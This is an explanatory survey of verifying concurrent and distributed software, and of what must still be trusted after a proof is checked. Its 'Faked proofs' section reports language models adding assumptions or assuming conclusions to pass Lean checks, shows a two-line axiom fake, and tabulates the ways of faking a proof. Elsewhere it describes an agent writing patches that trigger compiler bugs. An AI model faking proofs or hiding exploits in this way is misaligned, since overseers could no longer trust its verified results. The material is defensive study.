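Agents can now prove difficult theorems about concurrent and distributed designs, and proof checkers can check those proofs just as they check proofs about sequential programs. Proofs about the code itself are much rarer, so the evidence that a program matches its proved design usually comes from tests.

### What concurrency and distribution add

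A proof about a concurrent program has to hold for every interleaving of its threads, and there are usually far too many to list. For a distributed program, it also has to allow for messages that arrive late, twice or never, and for machines that crash. A postcondition only describes the state after a function finishes, but if the power fails halfway through, the recovery code has to start from whatever the function had already written to disk. The proof therefore has to show that the disk is recoverable after every step.

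Processors cause a further problem by reordering memory operations. Suppose x and y are both 0, and two threads run on separate cores:

| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| x := 1 | y := 1 |
| read y | read x |

These four steps can interleave in six ways, and the first step is always a write. If that write is x := 1, thread B later reads x and gets 1. If it is y := 1, thread A later reads y and gets 1. So at least one thread should read 1.

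On nearly all modern multicore processors, however, both threads can read 0. Writing to shared memory is slow, so each core puts the new value in a private queue, called a store buffer, and carries on with its next instruction:

| Step | Core A | Core B | x and y in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | puts x = 1 in its buffer | | 0, 0 |
| 2 | | puts y = 1 in its buffer | 0, 0 |
| 3 | reads y, gets 0 | | 0, 0 |
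| 4 | | reads x, gets 0 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | sends x = 1 to memory | | 1, 0 |
| 6 | | sends y = 1 to memory | 1, 1 |

Store buffers can break a simple lock. Suppose each of two threads sets its own variable to 1 to claim the lock, then checks that the other thread's variable is still 0. Both threads can pass the check and enter together if their writes are still in the buffers. A fence, an instruction that makes a core empty its buffer before it reads, prevents this. But a proof that considers only interleavings would accept the lock without the fence. To rule out the error, a proof must use a weak memory model, which precisely describes the reorderings that the processor allows.

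### Safety, liveness and linearizability

A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. MongoDB, a database company, checks a safety property of its replicated servers, that no committed write is ever lost, and a liveness property, that every server eventually learns of the newest committed write. A test can catch a safety violation, but no finite test can prove a liveness violation, because the awaited event might still happen after the test ends.

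Both safety and liveness properties are necessary, because a system that does nothing can satisfy its safety properties. For sequential code, the main liveness property is termination, which a programmer can prove with a loop variant. In a concurrent system, progress also depends on other threads and on the network, so the proof needs fairness assumptions. Weak fairness means that an action that stays possible must eventually happen. Strong fairness means that an action that repeatedly becomes possible must eventually happen, even if it is impossible in between.

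Linearizability is the usual safety standard for data that several threads or machines share. It requires every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. Suppose a store holds 0 and one client writes 1, with no other writes. A read that overlaps the write may return either value, but a read that starts after the write has finished must return 1. Once any client has read 1, every read that starts later must also return 1. Clients can therefore treat a linearizable group of servers as one machine that handles one request at a time.

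### Checking a design in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. Engineers at Amazon, MongoDB and Datadog use it to check designs. A specification has the form

Init ∧ □[Next] ∧ Fairness

which means that a run starts in a permitted state, that every step either is a permitted action or changes nothing, and that the fairness assumptions hold. The symbol □ means "always".

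*The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2026) models three computers that have to choose a leader. The model has 38 reachable states, and TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, confirms that none of them has two leaders. When a changed rule lets a computer vote twice, TLC finds a six-step run that ends with two leaders. In another version, a typo stops anything from happening. The safety check still passes, and TLC finds the fault only by checking the liveness property that some computer eventually becomes leader.

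With nine computers, the model has over a million states. TLC can check only finite cases, so a claim about any number of computers needs a proof. Even a proof covers only the model, which can misrepresent the code from the start or become outdated when the code changes.

Engineers can use trace validation to test whether a program matches its model. They record what the program does during test runs and check that the model allows each recorded step. MongoDB has used this method to compare its C++ code with a TLA+ model. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) warns that processing the recordings takes a lot of work, and that even deciding when the program should record an event is surprisingly hard.

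### Concurrent separation logic

Concurrent separation logic applies to the program itself. Peter O'Hearn and Stephen Brookes developed it in the early 2000s by adding ownership to Hoare's rules. A thread's precondition describes the memory it owns, and the thread may not touch any other memory. If two threads own separate memory, neither can interfere with the other, so each can have its own proof:

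from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, conclude {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}

Here C₁ ∥ C₂ runs both pieces of code concurrently, and P₁ ∗ P₂ means that conditions P₁ and P₂ hold for separate parts of memory.

Shared data belongs to a lock. A thread owns the data while it holds the lock, and has to restore an agreed invariant before releasing it. Take the counter that starts at 5 while two threads each add one, this time under a lock. The proof uses two bookkeeping variables, a and b, to record how much each thread has added. Only thread A may change a, and only thread B may change b. The lock's invariant is

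count = 5 + a + b

Thread A adds one to both count and a before releasing the lock, which preserves the invariant, and thread B does the same with count and b. When both have finished, a and b are 1, so count is 7. The proof covers all interleavings without examining them one by one.

The basic logic proves safety properties and assumes that the processor does not reorder memory operations. Later versions cover processors that do (weak memory) and some liveness properties. Iris is a framework for building such logics, and the Aria system re-proved Iris's lemmas, so agents can already handle the theory behind the method. Applying the method to a new program also requires working out which thread owns what and the invariant for each lock.

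### From protocol to running code

Refinement can connect a design to a running distributed program. In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this with three layers in Dafny: a short specification, a protocol, and the code for each machine. They proved that the protocol refines the specification and that the code refines the protocol.

Their introductory example is a lock that machines pass to one another. The specification's state is a list of every holder so far, such as [A, C, B], and the only permitted step is to add one machine to the end, so clearly only one machine holds the lock at a time. In the protocol, each machine stores a number and whether it holds the lock, and a message that passes on the lock carries the next number. The refinement proof must show that only the nth machine on the list ever announces itself as holder number n.

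The protocol proof treats each machine's step as instantaneous, but the steps of real machines overlap. Because the machines do not share memory, an operation on one can often swap places with an operation on another without affecting the result. Repeated swaps can turn any real run into one where the steps happen one after another. Dafny checked that the code meets the conditions for this rearrangement, but the argument that the rearrangement works was a short proof on paper.

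Hawblitzel and colleagues built a key-value store and a library that keeps copies of a service on several machines. Their specifications are 34 and 85 lines long, respectively. The whole project took about 3.7 person-years and produced 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof. Both systems worked the first time they ran, except for unverified parts such as the client.

They also proved liveness. A client that keeps repeating a request to the replicated service eventually gets a reply, provided enough machines keep running, none runs out of memory, and the network eventually delivers messages promptly. The systems could not recover from a crash using data on disk.

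Verdi, another project from 2015, used Rocq and divided the work differently. A programmer proves a program correct for a simple, reliable environment, and a verified transformer adds the mechanisms for handling faults. The largest transformer implemented Raft, a consensus protocol that lets several machines agree on one sequence of commands even if some crash. Verdi's proofs did not cover liveness.

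Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a third verified system. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
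| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success when the prover had crashed |

None of the bugs found in this long, deliberate search was in the verified protocols. Users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year, but those systems were much larger and had far more users, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

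All the bugs in connecting code were in Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet had none, probably because its proofs extended to the bytes of each network packet. One Verdi server crashed when another machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because code generated from a verified function ran out of stack memory. The proof had not covered memory use. None of the three systems ran several threads on one machine, so we can learn little from these results about weak memory.

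### Models written by machines

Proving a protocol correct does not help much if programmers depart from it. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, TW Lim reports that Antithesis, a company that sells testing for distributed systems, found bugs in every Raft implementation it examined, although researchers had proved the protocol correct. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this result, but the result fits Fonseca and colleagues' finding that the errors lie around the protocol.

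An agent can help by writing a model of the actual code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on eleven systems, from simple locks to large distributed services. It checks whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, matches recorded behaviour of the real system, and satisfies the required safety and liveness properties.

The developers later tested newer language models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports syntax scores near 100%, but average scores of only about 46% for matching the real system and 41% for the required properties. Most language models did well on simple locks but poorly on distributed systems.

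The language models often reproduced a textbook specification instead of describing the code. When asked to model the Raft code in etcd, a database that stores configuration data for computing clusters, Claude wrote a specification that closely resembled the one in the original Raft paper. It passed the syntax check and ran without errors, but contained little that was specific to etcd.

Claude Sonnet made two more subtle errors with ZooKeeper, a service that helps machines coordinate. In one, the model Claude wrote of ZooKeeper's leader elections kept a server's old vote when the server cast a new one, although in ZooKeeper the new vote replaces the old. If a server switches its vote from A to B, the model still counts the vote for A, which could help give A a false majority. A model checker could then report a bug that cannot occur in the real system.

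The other error was in how Claude's model handled election rounds. If a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Claude's model accepted messages only from the current round or earlier ones, so it could never process this message. This step occurs in every election, and a model checker would miss any bug that happens after it.

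These scores come from language models that wrote the specification without working as agents. The same team's agent, Specula, reads the code, decides what to model and revises its work, and it gets full marks for both matching the system and the required properties. A review, also called *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that the benchmark is narrow, because five of the benchmark's seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election. Trace validation also misses behaviour that nobody recorded. In one run, the test never used one locking operation, so there was no evidence about that part of the model.

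Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a more complete attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models of etcd's and HashiCorp's widely used Raft libraries, including features beyond the basic protocol. The team compared the models with test runs, patched the bugs it found, and repeated the process until every run matched and the models had proofs of Raft's main safety properties. One of these properties is that two machines never lead in the same term, which is Raft's name for an election round. People chose which features to model and reviewed the safety properties.

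The proofs cover the specific designs of these libraries, which is much more useful than another proof of Raft in general. But the evidence that the code follows those designs still comes from tests, so an untested sequence of events could make the program violate the model.

### Proofs written by machines

In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can prove existing TLA+ properties for all cases. They collected 16,459 specification-property pairs from 838 public code repositories and translated them into Verus in two ways. A rule-based translator produced 5,160 usable problems, and Claude Opus proved 3,094 of them. Agents produced 12,352 usable translations. The team took 500 of these from pairs already proved in the rule-based version, and Claude proved 492. The proofs cost about $2 each.

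Liveness was the hardest of the four kinds of property tested. Eleven language models each tried ten problems of each kind. They succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness problems, compared with 73 to 76 for each kind of safety property. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved all ten liveness problems, so the best models can now handle liveness proofs of this size.

A valid proof can be misleading if the specification is flawed. In one Raft-like protocol, the property to check was that no two machines lead in the same term. An agent claimed that the property was false and gave a ten-step run ending with two leaders. A second agent reviewed the claim and found that the first step was impossible. The specification required the next set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so a cluster of three or more machines could never leave its initial state, and the property held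 trivially.

The first agent's proof then succeeded because a similar contradiction stopped any machine in a cluster from becoming a candidate. The proof was valid but worthless, and it hid a real flaw, a rule that would let a machine vote twice in one term if the protocol ever reached that step. Checking the specification's liveness property, that some machine eventually becomes leader, would have exposed the problem because the property fails in every run with three or more machines.

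Strelbytska and colleagues used further checks to stop agents from faking proofs, but they cannot guarantee that every translation is faithful. They chose Verus because the specification, proof and Rust code can all be written in one language. An earlier project, Anvil, used Verus to verify programs that manage computing clusters, and its proofs covered liveness. TLA-Verus does not yet connect its proofs to running programs.

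Agents have also worked on the hardware that concurrent software depends on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor…*, designed a RISC-V processor whose cores run instructions out of order to save time. Their theorem, proved in Rocq, is a refinement for any number n of cores:

behaviours of n cores with shared memory ⊆ behaviours the RISC-V weak memory model allows

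The proof first shows that each core behaves like a simpler one that runs instructions in order, and then covers how several of these simpler cores interact. This separates the details of each core from the interactions between cores, as IronFleet does for machines.

The researchers designed the initial specifications and hardware, while agents helped build the hardware modules and wrote most of the proofs. Agents could freely change invariants and helper lemmas, because these do not affect the final theorem, but they needed approval to change the specifications or the agreed design. When an agent extended the published memory model, Lee and Kang compared about 500 lines of its definitions with the original by hand.

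An agent also found a bug in Lee and Kang's intermediate specification of a core. They had simplified the specification by leaving out the state of a read that the core is about to send to memory. The agent gave examples in which the specification allowed results that the in-order core could not produce, and correctly proposed restoring the missing state.

The agent needed help with atomic instructions, which read and change a value in one uninterruptible step. Its rule made each atomic write wait for the core's earlier writes, but the hardware can perform an atomic write while an earlier write to another address is still in the store buffer. Lee and Kang suggested adapting a related instruction's rule, and the agent did so.

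The theorem leaves out caches, the small, fast memories that real cores use, and the design lacks some features of fast commercial processors. But the theorem covers arbitrary programs and weak memory, and the design passed the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports.

Agents can also use formal models to find bugs without completing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 model the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on the timing of events.

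The fixes do not show that the rest of the library is correct. Tolmach and Klaus point out that the agent might have left out an error path or wrongly assumed that two operations could not overlap. They recommend comparing a model with the real program on the same inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did for Python. For concurrent code, the tester also has to control the timing, because a correct program may give different results on different runs.

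### What carries over from sequential code

Agents' ability to find proofs carries over well to concurrent and distributed code. Agents wrote most or all of the proofs in the work on Iris, TLA-Verus and the multiprocessor, which covers memory sharing, distributed protocols and processor reordering. Large sequential programs that share data only through a few locks or messages should also benefit directly, since most of their code can be verified with ordinary sequential proofs. An agent writing new software can choose such a design.

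Linearizability also makes some sequential specifications reusable. A specification for a single-threaded queue can also serve for the concurrent version, with the added requirement that every operation appears instantaneous. The fuzz harnesses that supplied OSS-Verify's theorems are less helpful, because a harness that makes one call at a time does not describe what should happen when calls overlap.

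The methods for verifying compiled code do not yet work for concurrent code. Antithesis notes that OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code, the system behind the Signal proofs, model only single-threaded code. The tools could in principle be extended, since weak memory models for RISC-V already exist and Lee and Kang used one. But a proof about threaded machine code would have to consider interference at every access to shared memory, and OSS-Verify's sequential proofs are already extremely long. Nobody can tell from the sequential results how much longer concurrent proofs would be.

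The missing link between TLA+ models and distributed programs is also a practical problem. IronFleet supplied it more than a decade ago for code written with verification in mind. Agents could reduce the 3.7 person-years this took, but someone would still have to describe accurately how the network, disks and operating system can fail. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found came from wrong assumptions about these parts.

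One obstacle is that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that machines will reach agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, as Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985. A protocol can still guarantee that the machines never disagree, but it needs randomness or an assumption about timing to ensure that they eventually decide. IronFleet, for example, assumes that the network eventually delivers messages promptly. Whoever runs the system has to make sure that the network satisfies that assumption.

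## What must still be trusted after a proof has been checked?

Once a computer has checked a proof, nobody needs to trust the person or machine that wrote it, as long as they could not tamper with the claim being proved. People must still trust the trusted computing base, which is everything that the result depends on but the verification does not check. This includes the proof checker, the model of the machine, often the compiler, and the specification, which may contain honest mistakes.

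### Proof-carrying code

George Necula built a whole method on this division of trust in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted computers to run a stranger's machine code safely. One use was packet filters, small programs that an operating system's kernel runs on each arriving network packet to decide which application should get it. The method has four steps:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet and write only to its own memory.
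2. The producer sends the machine code with a proof attached.
3. The consumer's own tool reads the code and generates a formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy. If an instruction reads byte i of a packet of length n, the formula requires 0 ≤ i < n at that point.
4. A small checker tests whether the attached proof proves this formula. If it does, the code runs without further checks.

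An attacker who alters the code also alters the formula, so the old proof will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy. The consumer therefore does not need a signature or any trust in the producer, which makes the method well suited to code from language-model agents. The producer also does the hard work of finding the proof, which the consumer can check quickly.

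The consumer still depends on the tool in step 3. Andrew Appel pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that the tool in one commercial version had about 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in any of them might let unsafe code through. He proposed proving safety directly from a definition of the processor instead. OSS-Verify and the Signal proofs take a similar approach, since their theorems are about compiled programs and a formal description of the processor.

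### Bugs in proof checkers

Proof assistants keep the trusted part small by separating the search for a proof from the checking of it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces the idea to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language in which only the functions for the rules of logic can create a theorem. Bugs in the rest of the system therefore can't produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq also store each finished proof as data, so a second, independently written kernel can recheck it.

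Kernels are programs too, so they can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted the disproof.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how this happened. Some parameters in the definition of a data type have no effect on its contents, and Lean's kernel failed to check them. An invalid term in one of these parameters led to a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Nanoda did check those parameters but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof was built to exploit both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier, so the current version would have rejected the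 proof. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a small example.

Paulson concluded that stored proofs are like a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down whenever the first one does. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, but such cases soon appeared. De Moura reports that an OpenAI model specialised in security found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught them all.

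Another bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel compares terms. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a false proof that works only when the short numerical fingerprints of certain terms happen to match. Rechecking the proof with the official kernel did not expose the error, because the same bug affected the second check. Nanoda and most of the other checkers listed reject the proof, but rpylean and nyaya accept it. Independent checkers are therefore worth having, if users choose good ones and keep them up to date. Paulson's doubt still partly applies to honest proofs, because these examples were all deliberate attacks on the kernel.

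Software around the kernel can mislead users too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up text. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

A tool called Comparator guards against many such tricks. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it relies on a sandbox that isolates the untrusted code and a program that exports the proof for separate checking. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a kernel bug GPT-5.6 Sol helped find in July did not affect Comparator's users, because the attack had to run in the same process as the kernel. But Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, that affected them unless they also used a checker such as nanoda.

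Rocq, which OSS-Verify uses, had similar problems in 2026, including flaws involving recursion. A proof by induction is a function that calls itself on smaller inputs, and the kernel must confirm that the calls end, because a function that calls itself forever could "prove" False. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of the kernel that checks this. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) records another inconsistency involving recursive functions, which Fedora fixed in its Rocq packages in October.

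OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a more worrying flaw in Rocq's kernel. Rocq sorts types into levels so that no type can contain itself, but the bug makes the kernel stop enforcing one of the rules between levels. This allows a proof of False that Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions reports as clean. The entry lists no fix.

Annotation-based verifiers have a much larger trusted base. For Dafny, it includes the translation of programs into formulas and the solver Z3. Z3 normally reports only whether it succeeded, and no small kernel checks its answer. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) reported 819 confirmed bugs in Z3 and another solver after a year of automated testing, 184 of which made a solver give a wrong answer. Only some wrong answers would let a faulty program pass; others would make a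 correct one fail. The surrounding scripts must also be trusted. IronFleet's build tool, for example, could report success after its prover had crashed.

### A verified proof checker

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes con-leche, a proof checker. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds, executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

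Two concerns about the trusted base remain, though neither is serious in practice. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in one could in principle have hidden a bug in the other. The proof also relies on the assumption about set theory, which is unavoidable in some form because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which are a more likely source of error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved with Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, refines the original algorithm. An error would now have to affect both Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's to get past both programs.

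### Compilers

Most proofs about source code assume that the compiler is correct and honest. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a dishonest compiler can hide its own tracks:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source: when compiling the login program, also accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second rule: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both rules.
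3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting program, and restores the original source.

Everyone who later builds the compiler from the clean source uses the infected program to do it, so the new compiler inherits both rules. Nobody can find the back door by reading the source of either program, or by proving that source correct.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from source s. Let s be the clean source of the suspect compiler A, and let T be an unrelated compiler. The test is:

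B = T(s), C = B(s), then compare C with A(s)

A and B both come from s, so they should behave identically even though their machine code differs. When they compile the same source, their outputs should match byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's back door and T does not, A(s) will contain it and C will not. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same source. T may have other faults, as long as it does not insert the same back door. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to examine that source.

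Ordinary compiler bugs are far more common than back doors. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to developers, and every compiler they tried both crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point.

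CompCert did much better. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in its unverified parts, but none in the verified core, even after about six processor-years of testing. One bug arose even though the proof was valid, because the proof relied on a formal model of the PowerPC processor that omitted a hardware limit. The instruction that reserves stack memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, which cannot go below −32,768, but CompCert produced instructions with values such as −44,432. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the code.

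Another approach is to check each compilation instead of the compiler. In 2013 the seL4 team did this for a version of its kernel by proving that the machine code from GCC, an ordinary compiler, matched the verified C code. A team can also replace the compiler with something smaller. According to Lean, Amazon's verified privacy library SampCert uses its own translator in place of Lean's compiler, so its developers have to trust the translator instead.

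### Proving the wrong program

A November 2026 study tested how much harm known compiler bugs can do in zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which blockchains use heavily. A zkVM lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly, so the other doesn't have to run it again. The proof covers the compiled program, not its source code, so if the compiler made a mistake, the zkVM will still produce a valid proof of the wrong result.

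*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) collected 88 known bugs that make Rust's compiler, or the LLVM software beneath it, produce wrong code. On SP1, a popular zkVM, 48 of these bugs made a test program give a wrong output. The study then compiled 13 existing programs from ten projects with both the faulty and the repaired compilers. Of the 552 combinations that compiled, 447 produced identical machine code with both compilers and nine differed only in layout. The other 96 gave the same outputs on every input tried, so these bugs seldom do harm by accident.

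An attacker could also exploit such bugs deliberately. Tan and colleagues asked a language-model agent to write patches that would look like routine improvements, leave the meaning of the source unchanged and trigger a known bug. The agent succeeded for 12 of 366 combinations of project and bug, in 11 of the 20 projects, and the median cost of attacking a project was about $40. In eight cases the program failed on a valid input. In the other four it gave a wrong output, and one of these made an Ethereum program reject a valid block of transactions.

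One patch was for a program that edits a signed photo and proves which edits it made. The patch handles small brightness changes itself and leaves the rest to the existing library. It stores the change as an 8-bit number, from −128 to 127. Negating −128 gives 128, which does not fit, so the patch checks for −128 and sends it to the library. The faulty compiler breaks this check, so the patch handles −128 itself and darkens the image by 0 instead of 128. The zkVM then proves that the unchanged photo is the darkened one.

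A reviewer could formally verify this patch and still miss the attack, because the source is correct. Proofs about the compiled code would help only if they covered the property the attack violates. A theorem like those in OSS-Verify would expose a crash introduced by the compiler, but leaving the photo undarkened doesn't cause a crash.

Tan and colleagues used published bugs that newer compilers have fixed. A project can protect itself from those by tracking the known bugs in its compiler version, but tracking doesn't help against a bug that only the attacker knows about.

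### The machine beneath the proof

A proof can only cover behaviour that its model of the machine includes, and most models leave out time. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret 16-byte code, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. A valid proof can show that the program accepts only the right code. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker who can measure the delay can work out the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

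Cryptographers avoid this by making every comparison take the same time, but the compiler may remove this protection. In 2024 Antoon Purnal showed that some versions of the Clang compiler did so with carefully written code for ML-KEM, the key-agreement method in SymCrypt and corecrypto, and the compiled code's timing depended on the secret.

Proofs also rely on a model in which memory keeps what a program writes to it. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) describes a Java program that passed all of Java's safety checks but filled memory with data arranged so that almost any memory error would be useful to an attacker. When Govindavajhala and Appel heated the memory chips until a bit changed, the program could take control about 70% of the time. They noted that the attack would also work on proof-carrying code. Critical systems usually counter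 such faults with error-correcting memory and duplicate processors, because a proof about the program cannot prevent them.

Unverified libraries are a more common problem. *Why Lean?* (De Moura, 2026) describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that an AI system translated into Lean and verified. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data always restores the original, for data under a gigabyte. The blog kirancodes.me reports that fuzzing lean-zip exposed a bug in Lean's runtime, the unverified C code beneath every Lean program. The bug was triggered by a crafted 156-byte ZIP file with a listed data size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. When the runtime added its 24-byte header to that number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so it reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous amount of data into them.

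This is the same kind of overflow that broke binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The fuzzer also found that lean-zip's archive reader did not check the claimed size, so a malicious file could stop the program from working. The theorem did not rule out either fault because it covers only data that the program itself compressed, and an attacker can supply any file.

Users can easily mistake a partly verified product for a wholly verified one. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified parts. Symbolic Software is one side of a bitter dispute, but both claims can be true, and attackers can also exploit bugs in the unverified parts of a library.

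### Faked proofs

The producer matters again if it can change what the checker is asked to check. In proof-carrying code the consumer generates the formula. An agent, however, often works in the same files that contain the theorem, and proof languages deliberately include ways to leave gaps while work is in progress. In Lean, two lines are enough to "prove" anything:

```
axiom shortcut : program_is_correct
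theorem main : program_is_correct := shortcut
```

The kernel correctly accepts this, because the conclusion does follow from the assumption.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) measured how often models do this by giving 303 logic puzzles in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, three times each. It found no systematic faking when a model wrote the assumptions, theorem and proof together, even with prompts that encouraged faking. The models usually reported failure instead.

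The result changed when the work was split into two stages. The model first translated the puzzle into Lean, then received that translation with instructions to leave it unchanged and write only the proof. GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 attempts (about 12%), and in more than half of these it assumed the conclusion. It tended to add assumptions after an earlier proof attempt had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an assumption only once, but it sometimes mistranslated the puzzle in the first stage.

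One puzzle shows why the second habit is harder to catch. A premise said that someone had won at a certain place, and the conclusion concerned an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an assumption, though it still answered "uncertain". Comparing the two stages immediately reveals the added assumption. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Both stages then agreed, and the proof was valid.

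The 12% comes from 2025 models working on puzzles, so it can't be used to estimate how often current agents fake proofs about software. It does show that telling a model not to change the claim is not enough. Agents can also damage claims without any apparent purpose, as they did when translating CompCert.

Most fakes have a mechanical remedy:

| Way to fake a proof | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
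| Leave a step unproved | Reject files that contain the language's markers for gaps |
| Add an assumption | List every assumption behind the theorem and allow only standard ones |
| Change the theorem or a definition | Compare them with a copy the agent cannot edit |
| Tamper with the checker while it runs | Export the proof and recheck it in a separate, isolated process |
| Exploit a bug in the kernel | Use several up-to-date kernels by different developers |
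| Mistranslate the requirement from the start | None that is reliable |

The forum post *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* recommends running the first two checks automatically on every change. A single check can miss an unsound proof. The second does not catch the Rocq flaw that is missing from the list of assumptions, and Zulip Chat Archive (2026) records a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed two simpler tools but not Comparator.

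Strelbytska and colleagues enforced such rules through the operating system when agents proved TLA+ properties in Verus. The agent that wrote the proof, the agent that reviewed it and the scripts that ran the checks each had a separate user account. Only the scripts could add a proof to the accepted version, after it had passed the checks and the reviewer had approved it. In their tests of other models, the model returned only the body of the proof and a program inserted it into the original file, so the model could not change the theorem.

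Exploiting a kernel bug is the most sophisticated way an agent could cheat. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, has warned that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, is "just so good at finding these backdoors". But Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Malicious code with a valid proof

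Even a genuine proof of an unaltered theorem rules out only the behaviour that the theorem forbids, so the program may still do harm. A packet filter proved to stay within its own memory can still discard every message from a particular sender. A login program can satisfy the specification "a user with the right password gets in" and still admit anyone who types a secret phrase. To rule that out, the specification must also require that nobody else gets in.

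Stronger specifications remove such tricks one at a time, but a malicious program can use any freedom they leave to leak information. Many ciphers need a fresh number for each message. The program sends this number unencrypted, and a specification may accept any number the program has not used before. A malicious program could choose numbers that contain pieces of the secret key, scrambled so that only the attacker can read them. Every message would still decrypt correctly, and the program would meet its specification.

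This gap matters less for accidental bugs, because few programmers would leak a key this way by mistake. But someone who writes malicious code can study the theorem and put the attack in behavior it doesn't cover. If the code's producer may be hostile, the specification has to limit everything the program can send, store or reveal, or the operating system has to enforce those limits. Verifying the operating system's kernel is one of the best uses of proof, because a kernel like seL4 can confine an untrusted program.

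### Proofs that nobody reads

Two famous attacks on program verification predate all these tools. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. They argued that nobody will do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. They added that the specifications of real programs are also long and liable to change.

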